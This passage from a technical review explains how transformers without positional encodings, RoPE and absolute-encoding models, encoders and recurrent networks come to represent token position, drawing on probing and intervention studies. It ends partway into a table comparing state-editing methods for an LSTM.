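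Rounding sets another limit. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits, and a single entry in that format cannot distinguish all neighbouring values of $1/t$ beyond about position 180. A network could get more precision by combining several heads. But Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) proved in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* that no NoPE transformer with fixed precision can tell odd counts from even ones on inputs of every length, whatever its depth or width. This rules out an exact counter that works at every length, but not one that works within a window of 1,024 tokens.

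Once a hidden state contains the index, later layers can turn it into an offset. Kazemnejad and colleagues give the token at position $t$ a query that contains the pair $(1, -t)$ and the token at position $i$ a key that contains $(i, 1)$. These entries contribute

$$1 \cdot i + (-t) \cdot 1 = -(t-i)$$

to the score, so each further token of distance lowers it by 1. This is the same kind of penalty that ALiBi adds by design.

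The proof shows only that suitable weights exist; training may not find them. If trained models used this construction in its simplest form, a probe should find position after the first layer, but Haviv and colleagues' probe found none there. Either the trained model builds up its position index over several layers, or the signal after the first layer was too faint for the probe to learn.

### Other traces of the same average

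Chi and colleagues found a position signal that needs no mark on the first token. In an untrained transformer, the attention scores are all close to zero, so each token again takes a nearly even average of everything up to its own position. The values being averaged are random vectors, which partly cancel. If each entry has a mean of 0 and a variance of $s^2$, the average of $m$ independent vectors has a variance of

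$$\frac{s^2}{m}.$$

The attention output at position 4 therefore has a quarter of the variance of the output at position 1, so the output vectors tend to get shorter along the sequence.

This signal survives layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a standard spread, because the layer first adds the attention output to the token's own vector, whose variance does not depend on position. With Chi and colleagues' settings, the attention part has about 236 times the variance of the token's own part at position 1, 2.4 times at position 100 and 0.46 times at position 512. Rescaling the sum leaves these proportions unchanged, so a later layer or a probe can still use them.

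The variance account also explains the blur at late positions, where $1/m$ changes little from one position to the next. It explains the failure of masked language models as well, because without a causal mask every token averages over the whole text and the variance is the same at every position. Chi and colleagues suggest that the lowest layers are hard to probe because the variances there are tiny. When they trained a 12-layer NoPE model on web text, attention in the lowest layer stayed nearly even and the variance still shrank with position, but higher layers departed from this pattern.

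Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, looked at the directions of the vectors instead of their lengths. The averages at positions 9 and 10 have nine tokens in common, while those at positions 5 and 10 have only five. For even averages of unrelated vectors, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) between positions $t-d$ and $t$ is

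$$\sqrt{\frac{t-d}{t}},$$

which gives 0.95 for positions 9 and 10 and 0.71 for positions 5 and 10. Nearby tokens therefore have similar hidden states, and attention, which compares vectors, could use this to estimate how far apart two tokens are.

All of these signals come from the same running average. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' head, the signal is how much of the first token is left in the average. For Chi and colleagues it is the size of the average, and for Zuo and colleagues it is how much two averages overlap. A network could use more than one of these signals.

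### Which signal do trained models keep?

A text made of one repeated token can in principle distinguish the accounts. The average of any number of identical vectors is the same vector, so its variance doesn't shrink and all positions look alike. Without a distinct first token, all positions have identical hidden states at every layer, and nothing can recover position. The $1/t$ head works perfectly if the first token is distinct. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed all input tokens were different, which is not true of real text.

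Zuo and colleagues compared variance and similarity in trained networks. They trained six-layer NoPE models with 10.6 million parameters on digit tasks such as adding or reversing numbers. They scored similarity as the proportion of cases in which the closer of two earlier tokens is also the more similar one, and variance by how consistently it ranks the tokens in order. Random vectors score about 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

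| Trained on | Similarity, layer 2 | Variance, layer 2 | Similarity, layer 6 | Variance, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Reversal | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Finding a digit | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Reordering | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Before training, both scores were at least 0.9 in every layer on every task. After training, similarity mostly kept its order, but variance often did not. This agrees with Chi and colleagues' observation that only the lowest layer of their trained model matched the theory. But the inputs in the digit tasks were only 9 to 22 tokens long, and differences in similarity shrink farther from the start. At position 1,000, evenly weighted averages one token apart have a similarity of 0.9995 and those five tokens apart 0.9975, a difference that other variation could easily hide.

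Zuo and colleagues also trained probes on inputs of 32 tokens, using digits 5 to 9 for training and 0 to 4 for testing. In almost every layer, the best predictor of a token's position was its similarity to the last token. The comparison somewhat favours similarity, because every input had the same length, so a token's distance from the last token determined its position. Similarity also uses two hidden states, whereas the variance and the full vector come from one. In layers 2 to 6 of the trained models, the full vector was still a better predictor than its variance, so the hidden states must encode position in some form besides variance.

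On untrained networks, the probe that received the full vector did worst. Zuo and colleagues took this to mean that a network has no absolute position information before training, which conflicts with Chi and colleagues' result. The way the probes were trained may explain the conflict. Chi and colleagues continually gave theirs new random vectors, which favors learning a rule that works for any content. A probe that sees averages of only five digits can learn a rule specific to those digits, which will fail on the other five.

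Kazemnejad and colleagues compared how trained models distribute their attention. They trained models of about 107 million parameters, each with a different position encoding, to turn commands such as "jump twice and run left" into sequences of actions. To compare two models, they found the pair of heads in each layer, one from each model, with the most similar attention weights. The NoPE model, which has no position encoding, was closest to the model with T5's relative encoding and furthest from those with absolute encoding and RoPE. This is fairly weak evidence about the whole network, because one matching pair of heads per layer is enough for a good score. It also doesn't show whether the hidden states contain a position index, since a head can favour nearby tokens either way.

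The evidence does not show which mechanism is responsible. Zuo and colleagues conclude that variance and similarity together probably cannot explain how their models solve position-dependent tasks perfectly. Interventions would distinguish the possible mechanisms better. For example, rescaling all attention outputs to the same length would remove the variance signal without changing their directions, and deleting the first token's contribution from a head would disable the $1/t$ count.

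### How local layers keep the signal from fading

All these signals weaken as the text gets longer, because each new token changes the average less. Dawes and colleagues showed that hybrid models avoid the problem. In their main design, half the layers use sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to itself and the tokens just before it, up to a fixed number $w$. The other half are global NoPE layers, which attend to the whole text so far.

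With even attention, each token in a window layer gets the average of the last $w$ tokens. Two such averages have $w-d$ tokens in common if they are $d$ tokens apart, so their similarity is

$$1 - \frac{d}{w}$$

up to a distance of $w$, and zero beyond it. This is the overlap argument of Zuo and colleagues applied to a window, and the position in the text has dropped out of the formula. With a window of 128, tokens 100 places apart have a similarity of 0.22 anywhere in the text. In a global layer their similarity would be 0.95 at position 1,000 and 0.99 at position 8,000.

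The layer adds this output to the hidden state, which makes hidden states at nearby positions more alike. A later global layer multiplies the hidden states by its query and key matrices. If training has aligned these matrices so that similar states get higher attention scores, each token attends more to its recent neighbours. The global layer then behaves as if it had a relative position encoding.

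Dawes and colleagues checked each step in models of 120 million and 350 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Nearby tokens were more similar after the first window layer even in an untrained network, and the effect grew with training and depth. The scores in the global layers depended little on distance at first, but became higher for recent tokens early in training.

Some of this similarity could come from the text itself, since neighbouring words tend to be about the same thing, so Dawes and colleagues repeated the measurements with random tokens. Nearby hidden states were still more similar than distant ones, but the preference for recent tokens appeared less consistently in the scores.

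They also varied the window from 64 to 4,096 tokens. With smaller windows, similarity fell more steeply and predictions were better, even though the window layers had access to less of the text. When the window layers had no RoPE either, models with large windows failed to learn properly. One would expect this if the global layers depend on local mixing for information about distance. But changing the window affects more than similarity, so the comparison does not prove that the steeper fall caused the better predictions.

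Local mixing explains how a hybrid can have information about offsets even though, as Puvvada and colleagues found, a probe cannot recover the index. It doesn't explain why the index is missing, since the global layers still have a causal mask and could compute $1/t$. Perhaps hybrids don't learn to track the index because a simpler signal of distance is available.

### NoPE layers in current models

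One practical reason to leave out the encoding is that RoPE often fails on texts longer than those in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on computer code in sequences of 1,024 tokens. On one group of longer files, with 1,400 tokens of context, the RoPE model had a perplexity of 252 and the NoPE model 2.12. The NoPE model's predictions also deteriorated beyond about 1,800 tokens.

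Most current designs remove the positional encoding from only some layers. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes a trend towards RoPE in local layers and NoPE in global ones. He elsewhere lists SmolLM3, Tiny Aya, Arcee Trinity and Sarvam 105B among typical users of NoPE layers. Llama 4 Scout also alternates NoPE and RoPE layers, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). The layers that keep RoPE still have a causal mask, so position can enter their hidden states in the same way.

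Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has no positional encoding in any layer. Raschka calls it the first frontier-level model of this kind. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and a context of about a million tokens. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which updates a running memory one token at a time, is used in 69 layers. The other 24 are global layers, which attend to the whole text. SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, attributes the model's position information to the KDA layers. Three KDA layers come before every global layer except the last, which directly follows another global layer, so even the first global layer receives hidden states that KDA layers have already shaped. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps all 69 KDA layers and replaces the other 24 with layers that select up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query.

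KDA fits the local-mixing account because its memory fades. If each step multiplies the contribution of older tokens by a factor $\lambda$ below 1, two outputs $d$ tokens apart have a similarity of about $\lambda^d$, again regardless of the length of the text. Dawes and colleagues found the predicted pattern in both the hidden states and the global-layer scores of their own KDA hybrids. But those models had at most 350 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 8,000 times as many.

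The image generator in *Chimera* (2026) shows that global layers don't need a causal mask if other layers supply the order. It has three KDA layers for every global layer, and neither kind uses positional encoding. The global layers attend in both directions, so on their own they would treat the image as an unordered collection of patches. The order most likely comes from the KDA layers, which process the patches in sequence, much like a recurrent network.

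## How much position survives in models with absolute or rotary encodings?

Most open language models have both a causal mask and RoPE, which makes attention depend on the offset between two tokens without encoding their absolute positions. Attention in trained RoPE models still varies with absolute position, although RoPE alone should give two words three tokens apart the same score at the start of a text and a thousand tokens later. Models such as GPT-2 add absolute position at the input, so the question for them is how far into the network that information lasts.

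### Where RoPE's cancellation ends

Suppose that the contents of the tokens make no difference, so that the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is some function $f(i-j)$ of their offset. If we number the tokens from 0, token $i$ attends to $i+1$ tokens, itself included, and softmax gives token $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}}.$$

The numerator depends only on the offset, but the denominator has $i+1$ terms, so the weight depends on $i$.

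How long this lasts depends on $f$. If $e^{f}$ is 1 at offset 0 and halves with each step back, the first token's weight on itself is 1, the second's is 0.667, the third's is 0.571 and the tenth's is 0.5005. By then the denominator is close to its limit of 2, so the weights barely depend on the index. If $f$ is constant, the weight is $1/(i+1)$, as in the running average that a NoPE model can use to count, and it keeps falling as $i$ grows.

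The index can also affect the attention scores. Once the attention weights depend on $i$, so do the attention outputs, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from those outputs. RoPE's rotations cancel the absolute index when a score is computed, but the queries and keys they rotate can still depend on it.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, proved that the mask has this effect even in a transformer with no learned weights, feed-forward networks or positional encoding. If the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their formula for the second-layer score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, now numbered from 1, simplifies to

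$$s_{ij} = \frac{2(e+j-1)}{n_i\,n_j}, \qquad n_i = \sqrt{(2e+i-1)^2 + i - 1},$$

with $e \approx 2.718$. The first two tokens get a score of 0.15, and tokens 49 and 50 get 0.03, although both pairs are neighbours. When Kim and colleagues added RoPE to their simulation, pairs with the same offset still got different scores, but only with the mask on. They found the same unevenness in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B.

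### Measuring the leak

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) measured how much attention depends on token index in Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. It used 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens and sampled 4,000 token pairs for each attention head.

For each head they fitted two regressions. The first predicts attention from the offset alone, with a separate free value for every offset. A straight line would not do, because RoPE's effect on the scores is a sum of cosines, and whatever the line failed to fit could pass for absolute position. The second regression adds the two indices $i$ and $j$, and the leak is the improvement:

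$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{offset and indices}} - R^2_{\text{offset}}$$

The highest value for any one head was 0.05 in Llama, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. Most heads leaked much less, with a mean of 0.012 in Llama. Random tokens gave almost the same mean (0.011 to 0.013), so the way Wikipedia articles open cannot explain the leakage.

These figures describe attention and don't measure how well a probe would recover position from the hidden states. They may also understate the leak, because the second regression includes the indices only as linear terms, while the denominator's effect is nonlinear.

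Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from the trained networks to separate the two routes. Every token then attends to all 256 tokens, so the denominator has the same number of terms at every position, and they attribute the remaining leak to position information in the hidden states. The table shows the mean $\Delta R^2$ by the position of the attending token, with the larger Llama-3.2-3B replacing the 1B model.

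| Tokens | Llama, mask | Llama, no mask | Mistral, mask | Mistral, no mask | Qwen, mask | Qwen, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.296 | 0.114 | 0.313 | 0.161 | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| 6–12 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| 13–25 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 101–200 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The leak is concentrated in the first five tokens, where the denominator changes fastest. Removing the mask reduced the leak in those tokens by 62% in Llama, 49% in Mistral and 80% in Qwen.

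I would not lean on the exact split, and neither should a reader who wants to quote it.

The split assumes that the two sources simply add up, and that removing the mask doesn't change the hidden states' contribution. But these networks were trained with a mask, and removing it changes every hidden state. For tokens 6 to 12 in Llama and Mistral, the leak was slightly larger without the mask, which would make the mask's contribution negative, although Ruscio and colleagues say those differences are within the margin of error.

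The overall shares are also inconsistent. The share of the leak that survives without the mask, averaged over all heads, is 35% in Llama-3.2-3B, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral. When the share is calculated for each layer and then averaged, the figures are 62%, 21% and 66%. Mistral's layers range from about 50% to 90%, so its overall share could not be 12% if both came from the same measurements.

It is also unclear what the regressions predict. Ruscio and colleagues describe the target as the raw scores, but the softmax denominator affects only the scores after softmax. If they did use raw scores, the mask must have affected them through the hidden states, as in Kim and colleagues' proof. In either case, the leak exists and is concentrated near the start.

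### Position in the hidden states of RoPE decoders

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, looked at the hidden states directly. They ran 32,000 texts of equal length through each model and averaged the hidden states at each position. Content differs from text to text and mostly averages out, so what remains is a vector for the position:

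$$p_{l,t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} h^{s}_{l,t}$$

Averaging the hidden states at each position across texts gives one vector per position. In versions of the small model TinyLlama, only about the first four of these vectors were distinct after the first layer. By the seventh layer, all 2,048 were. The first-layer pattern also appeared in Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B.

Averaging the hidden states at each position across many texts can reveal a position signal far too weak to locate a single token. Averaging over 32,000 independent texts shrinks the random variation from content by a factor of about 179, the square root of 32,000. Different averages at different positions therefore show that position affects the hidden states, but a probe may still be unable to read position from a single hidden state.

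To find out where later positions get their position vectors, Dong and colleagues edited the values that attention reads from the first four tokens, removing the part that distinguishes those positions from the average position. In TinyLlama with RoPE, the position vectors beyond token 256 then had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the originals, and perplexity rose from 6 to over 1,000. The same edit to tokens 4 to 256 left the similarity at 0.99 and perplexity at 6.1. Llama-3-8B also broke down when they edited its first tokens.

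Deleting the first tokens' values did much less damage, with a similarity of 0.84 and a perplexity of 12 in TinyLlama, possibly because later tokens attend so strongly to the first ones that an ordinary value there adds a large, unfamiliar vector to every hidden state. If so, perplexity may have jumped to over 1,000 more because of that disturbance than because of lost position.

### Attention sinks and the first token

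A token that draws a large share of attention from all later tokens is called an attention sink, and it is usually the first. Under a causal mask the first token can attend only to itself. Leaving out normalisation, Ruscio and colleagues write its update from one layer to the next as

$$x_0^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{FFN}_l\big(x_0^{(l)} + W_O W_V x_0^{(l)}\big),$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices that produce the values and the attention output. No other token appears in the formula, so the first token's identity fixes its hidden state at every layer. Llama and Mistral begin every text with the same start-of-text token. Across eight prompts, its hidden states were identical at every layer that Ruscio and colleagues measured, and in the middle layers they were about 14 times as long as a typical token's.

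This gives later tokens a fixed landmark. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask, some leak remained, and replacing the start token's embedding with that of a random token reduced it by 40% among the first five tokens. But this experiment doesn't measure the landmark's effect in normal operation, because without the mask the first token can attend to the whole text and its path is no longer closed. Position also doesn't lie along a single direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction that best predicts position lowered the mean leak by only 3%, while switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17%.

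Ruscio and colleagues argue that attention sinks depend on the token rather than its position. In Llama-3.2-1B, moving the start token to the ninth position created a strong sink there, and putting an uncommon random token first suppressed the sink at the start. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that position matters too, and that the balance between the two depends on the model. It counts a sink in each head where a position receives more than 30% of attention on average. After the start token was swapped with the 16th token in Llama-3.2-3B, the first position was still a sink in 89% of heads, and the start token was one in 43%. In Mistral, the first position was a sink in 17% of heads and the start token in 64%.

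Kiya and colleagues then asked why the first token becomes an attention sink. Giving its key the rotation of a random later position barely changed the sink in Llama. Forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself, as the first token must, turned it into a sink in 74% of Llama-3.2-3B's heads, up from 0.1%.

One explanation for why the first token stands out is that it receives its own value vector unmixed, while most tokens receive a blend of several. Repeating a single token throughout a text tests this, because all the value vectors are then identical and blending them changes nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, the extremely large activations that normally mark the first token appeared at every position in such a text. The results were consistent in three of the five models tested, but weaker and more input-dependent in Mistral and Pythia. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the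 next step to one layer. That layer amplifies the first token's hidden state into nearly the same direction for every input, and attention sinks appear in the layers after it.

GPT-2 reaches a similar result from its table of position vectors. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, passed each position vector $p_i$ through the first layer's feed-forward network on its own:

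$$E_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}(p_i)$$

They compared $E_i$ with the change caused by adding $p_i$ to a real token. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first, so the network produces much the same position signal whatever the word. This comparison leaves out the first layer's attention and normalisation. With both included, the similarity at the first position was 0.76.

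In GPT-2, tokens in the second half of the input gave the first token 56% of their attention. This share fell to 1.7% when Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the first position vector with the second, but stayed at 56% when they erased the first token's word embedding. Swapping the processed signals $E_1$ and $E_2$ after the feed-forward network reduced the share to 3.5%, while swapping only the raw position vectors at that point had almost no effect. The later layers therefore depend on a transformed version of the position index, at least for finding the first token.

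### Encoders without a mask

Encoders, which read a whole text at once and have no causal mask, make it easier to see what the encoding itself contributes. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained six-layer encoders on the same data to fill in hidden words. One had a learned table of absolute positions, one a learned relative encoding and one RoPE. They fitted linear probes on 400 documents of 512 tokens and tested them on 100 others. The R² for a token's index was:

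| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Relative | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The paper gives the index probe's score at the absolute encoder's last layer as 0.34 in its text but 0.24 in its results table. The lower figure is probably right, because a second probe, for the number of the sentence or other segment containing a token, scored 0.23 at that layer and stayed within 0.05 of the index probe at every earlier layer.

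The RoPE encoder does represent a more local position, which is how far a token is through its own segment. A probe for this reached 0.73 at layer 2, close to the absolute encoder's 0.80. Punctuation marks the segment boundaries, and a relative encoding can supply a token's offset from them. The index may be partly recoverable for a similar reason, since a relative encoding can also supply offsets from the ends of the text.

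A RoPE decoder gets position information from the growing softmax denominator and from a first token that attends only to itself, neither of which a RoPE encoder has. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) compared masked and unmasked models on data with strong position biases. Without positional encoding, the masked model developed a clear bias toward the start that the unmasked one lacked, but it could not learn a bias toward the end. With sinusoidal encoding or RoPE, models learned both biases, with or without the mask. This suggests that the mask mainly marks the beginning of a text, although Haviv and colleagues' probes recovered much more position information from a larger NoPE model.

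It remains uncertain how much encoders and decoders differ, because Ruscio and colleagues measured attention, Dong and colleagues measured averages, and Lequeu and colleagues measured what a probe can read from single hidden states. Applying the same linear probe to a RoPE encoder and a RoPE decoder, trained on the same texts, would give a direct comparison.

### Why position fades near the output

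The absolute encoder's R² falls from 0.82 to 0.24 in a single layer. Lequeu and colleagues blame the training task. The model scores each candidate word $v$ by multiplying the last hidden state by a vector $u_v$ for that word. If the hidden state is a content part $c$ plus a position part $p$, the score is

$$u_v \cdot (c + p) = u_v \cdot c + u_v \cdot p.$$

The second term raises or lowers a word's score according to position alone, which helps only to the extent that position predicts the word. There is also no later attention layer to use $p$. Training may therefore shrink the position part or overwrite it with content.

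They tested this with an encoder that stores position in 48 entries, separate from the 720 it uses for content. When the word predictor read only the content entries, a probe still found the index with an R² of 0.92 at layer 4, the last layer whose position entries receive any training. When the predictor read all 768 entries, position information dropped sharply in the last layer. This is good evidence for the argument in small encoders that fill in hidden words. Haviv and colleagues found that position also becomes harder to recover in the final layers of decoders. The same argument applies there, but nobody has run the equivalent test.

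Position can also fade for other reasons. In *P-Transformer*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) probed six-layer translation encoders with sinusoidal encodings, whose last layer feeds a decoder instead of a word predictor. Both encoders they compared kept position well through layer 3. At the top layer of the encoder trained on single sentences, a linear classifier found the exact index 62.2% of the time and came within three places 95.1% of the time, so approximate position mostly survived. In the encoder trained on whole documents, the figures were 0.5% and 1.4%.

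The document encoder that lost position had also failed to converge in training on a small collection of about 10,900 documents. On a larger collection, a document encoder did preserve position, so length alone does not explain the loss. Li and colleagues argue that the loss of position caused the training failure, because the decoder could not tell where in the source to attend. Training succeeded when they added the position vectors again to the queries and keys, which supports their argument. But a network that has not learned to translate may also not have learned to preserve position. They ran their probes on trained models, so the results cannot show which problem came first.

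## How do recurrent networks store order?

A transformer keeps a vector for every token it has read, so later layers can use any of them. A recurrent network keeps a single state of fixed size and updates it at every step. To repeat "dog bites man" after reading it, the network must have all three words and their order in its state after "man". Researchers can still test whether they can recover the current token's index from this state, but it is just as important to test whether they can recover which token appeared at each earlier position.

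*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) points out that Mamba, a newer recurrent alternative to the transformer, also compresses all its input so far into a state of fixed size.

### Binding tokens to positions

Adding up one vector per word would lose the order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a remedy from cognitive science called a tensor product representation. It gives each token a vector $f_i$ and its position a vector $r_i$, multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other (written $\otimes$), and adds up the results:

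$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ turn the sum into a state of the right size.

To test whether trained networks do something equivalent, McCoy and colleagues trained GRUs (gated recurrent units, a type of recurrent network) to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They fitted the formula to the networks' states and gave the fitted vectors to each network's decoder, the part that writes the output. On all three tasks, the decoder still produced the right list more than 99% of the time on average, provided that the position vectors encoded each letter's position counted from both ends of the list.

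The best way to count positions depended on the task. For reversing, counting from the end alone worked nearly as well as counting from both ends, while counting from the start worked poorly. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018), GRUs that repeated digits showed the opposite pattern, with 87% accuracy for counting from the start and 11% for counting from the end. For sorting letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, a formula with no positions was enough.

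### Onion representations

In small GRUs, a token's position vector can be little more than a scaling factor. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. During repetition, each token the network produced became its next input. The hidden states had 48 to 1,024 entries. Networks with 48 entries repeated 95% of test sequences perfectly, those with 64 repeated 97%, and larger ones repeated all of them.

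A GRU updates its state by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is new content computed from the current token and the old state, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the gate $z_t$ has values between 0 and 1. In the 64-entry networks, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network can read the tokens back only by peeling them off from the largest to the smallest.

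Suppose there are two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the network stores the first token of a sequence at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1. The four possible sequences give these states:

| Sequence | State | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| A A | (1.1, 0) | A |
| A B | (1, 0.1) | B |
| B A | (0.1, 1) | A |
| B B | (0, 1.1) | B |

To repeat "A B", the network first outputs A, the token with the largest entry. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts it at scale 1, which leaves (0, 0.1). B now has the largest entry, so the network outputs B. The same steps work for "A A", where subtracting the first A leaves (0.1, 0).

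A linear probe cannot recover the second token from these four states, because they lie on a straight line and the second token alternates along it in the order A, B, A, B. The probe can split the line at only one point, so it classifies at most three of the four states correctly. The second position also has no separate subspace, since both positions use the same two directions and differ only in scale.

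In longer sequences, each token has to outweigh everything stored after it. If each scale is $\gamma$ times the one before, the later scales add up to less than $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the current one. This ratio is below 1 if $\gamma$ is under 0.5. A toy model that Csordás and colleagues built with $\gamma = 0.4$ repeated its validation sequences perfectly. At that value, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, so numerical precision limits how many tokens such a state can hold.

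An onion representation helps a small network because it needs only one direction per token. With thirty tokens and nine positions, a separate direction for each token-position pair would require 270 directions, far more than the 64 entries in the hidden state.

### Editing the state

Csordás and colleagues first expected each position to have its own linear subspace. They tested this by learning a rotation of the final state and assigning each rotated entry to at most one position. They then replaced the entries for one or more positions with those from another sequence and let the GRU decode the result. If the subspaces exist, the output should change only at those positions. They repeated the test with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

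For the onion account, they replaced a token at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference between two learned token vectors:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

Here $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned, with separate values for each entry of the state. In the two-token example, changing the B in "A B" to A means adding 0.1 × (1, −1) to (1, 0.1). The result is (1.1, 0), the state for "A A". The table shows how often the edited state produced exactly the intended sequence.

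| Entries in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The largest networks have a separate subspace for each position. Their gates close sharply and at different times, which freezes some entries after each token. The paper's introduction lists the 128-entry networks among those with such subspaces, but the 1% figure in its results contradicts this.

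The onion edit also works on the largest networks, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a mixture of decay rates can imitate the sharper gates. The evidence that small networks use an onion code therefore depends on the linear edits failing there. As a control, the researchers trained 64-entry GRUs that did not receive their own output while repeating, and the linear edit for pairs of tokens worked 95% of the time. This makes the failure more convincing, because the method can find subspaces in a state that small if they exist.

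Onion codes suit tasks that require repeating a sequence in order, but they give no direct access to a token at a given position, such as the fifth. It is unclear whether larger models trained on real text use them. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) reviews work that reports that a token's influence in Mamba fades exponentially with distance. The newest token therefore has the largest scale, so peeling would return the tokens in reverse order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that such models could learn onion codes but did not test any.

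### Separating time from input

With attention, a recurrent decoder can look back at the encoder's state at every time step, so no single state has to hold the whole sequence. The decoder does need to find the right step. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, studied how it does so by splitting each hidden state into three parts:

$$h_t = \mu_t + \chi_x + \Delta h_t$$

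The temporal part $\mu_t$ is the average state at time step $t$ over many inputs, similar to the averages Dong and colleagues computed for transformers. The input part $\chi_x$ is the average of what remains after subtracting $\mu_t$ when the current word is $x$, and $\Delta h_t$ is the remainder after subtracting both parts. The attention score is the dot product of a decoder state and an encoder state. Since each state has three parts, the score splits into nine terms, one of which compares the two temporal parts.

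In a task that replaced each symbol with a fixed counterpart, the temporal term accounted for essentially all of the attention. The encoder's and decoder's temporal parts traced matching, roughly circular paths, and the decoder attended to the encoder step at the same place on the path. When the output was reversed, one path flipped. For commands such as "run left", which becomes "LTURN RUN", the temporal term still supplied over 77% of the score. It contributed much less in English-to-French translation, where no single term dominated, and almost nothing in alphabetical sorting, where the correct input position depends on the letters.

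The hidden states also differed between tasks. In the recurrent network with attention, subtracting the temporal part removed 90% of the variance among states for the same word in the command task, but only 8% in translation.

Aitken and colleagues also ran the trained networks with zeros in place of words. In the symbol task, the recurrent encoder's state followed nearly the same path as its temporal part, differing on average by about 7% of the state's length. The encoder's recurrence therefore tracks position almost independently of the words.

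Splitting hidden states into a time-step part, an input part and a leftover explained little in networks without attention. Their encoder states clustered by time step, so a probe could probably predict a word's position well. The input part reflects only the current word, so information about the earlier words and their order must be in the leftover. As the network read, its states branched like a tree according to the words so far. Onion codes are one way to organise the leftover.

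### Does the direction turn as well?

In the onion account, a token keeps the same direction at every position. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an LSTM, another type of gated recurrent network, trained to repeat English words. Its encoder and decoder each have one layer of 128 units. It learned from the 30,000 most frequent English words, spelled with a set of 42 phonemes (speech sounds).

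Momeni and colleagues measured how much each phoneme changed the encoder's state. Phonemes later in the word changed it less, as in an onion representation. But the same phoneme changed the state in similar directions only at nearby positions. At distant positions, the directions were nearly perpendicular.

They therefore proposed a spiral, in which the scale decays and the direction turns with position. To test it, they used the same kind of edit as Csordás and colleagues but multiplied a decaying $s_j$ by a rotation whose angle grows steadily with $j$, as in RoPE. The rotation acts on the scales, not the phoneme vectors, so an entry's scale can change sign from one position to the next. The table shows how often the decoder produced the intended phonemes after an edit to one of them.

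| Edit | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
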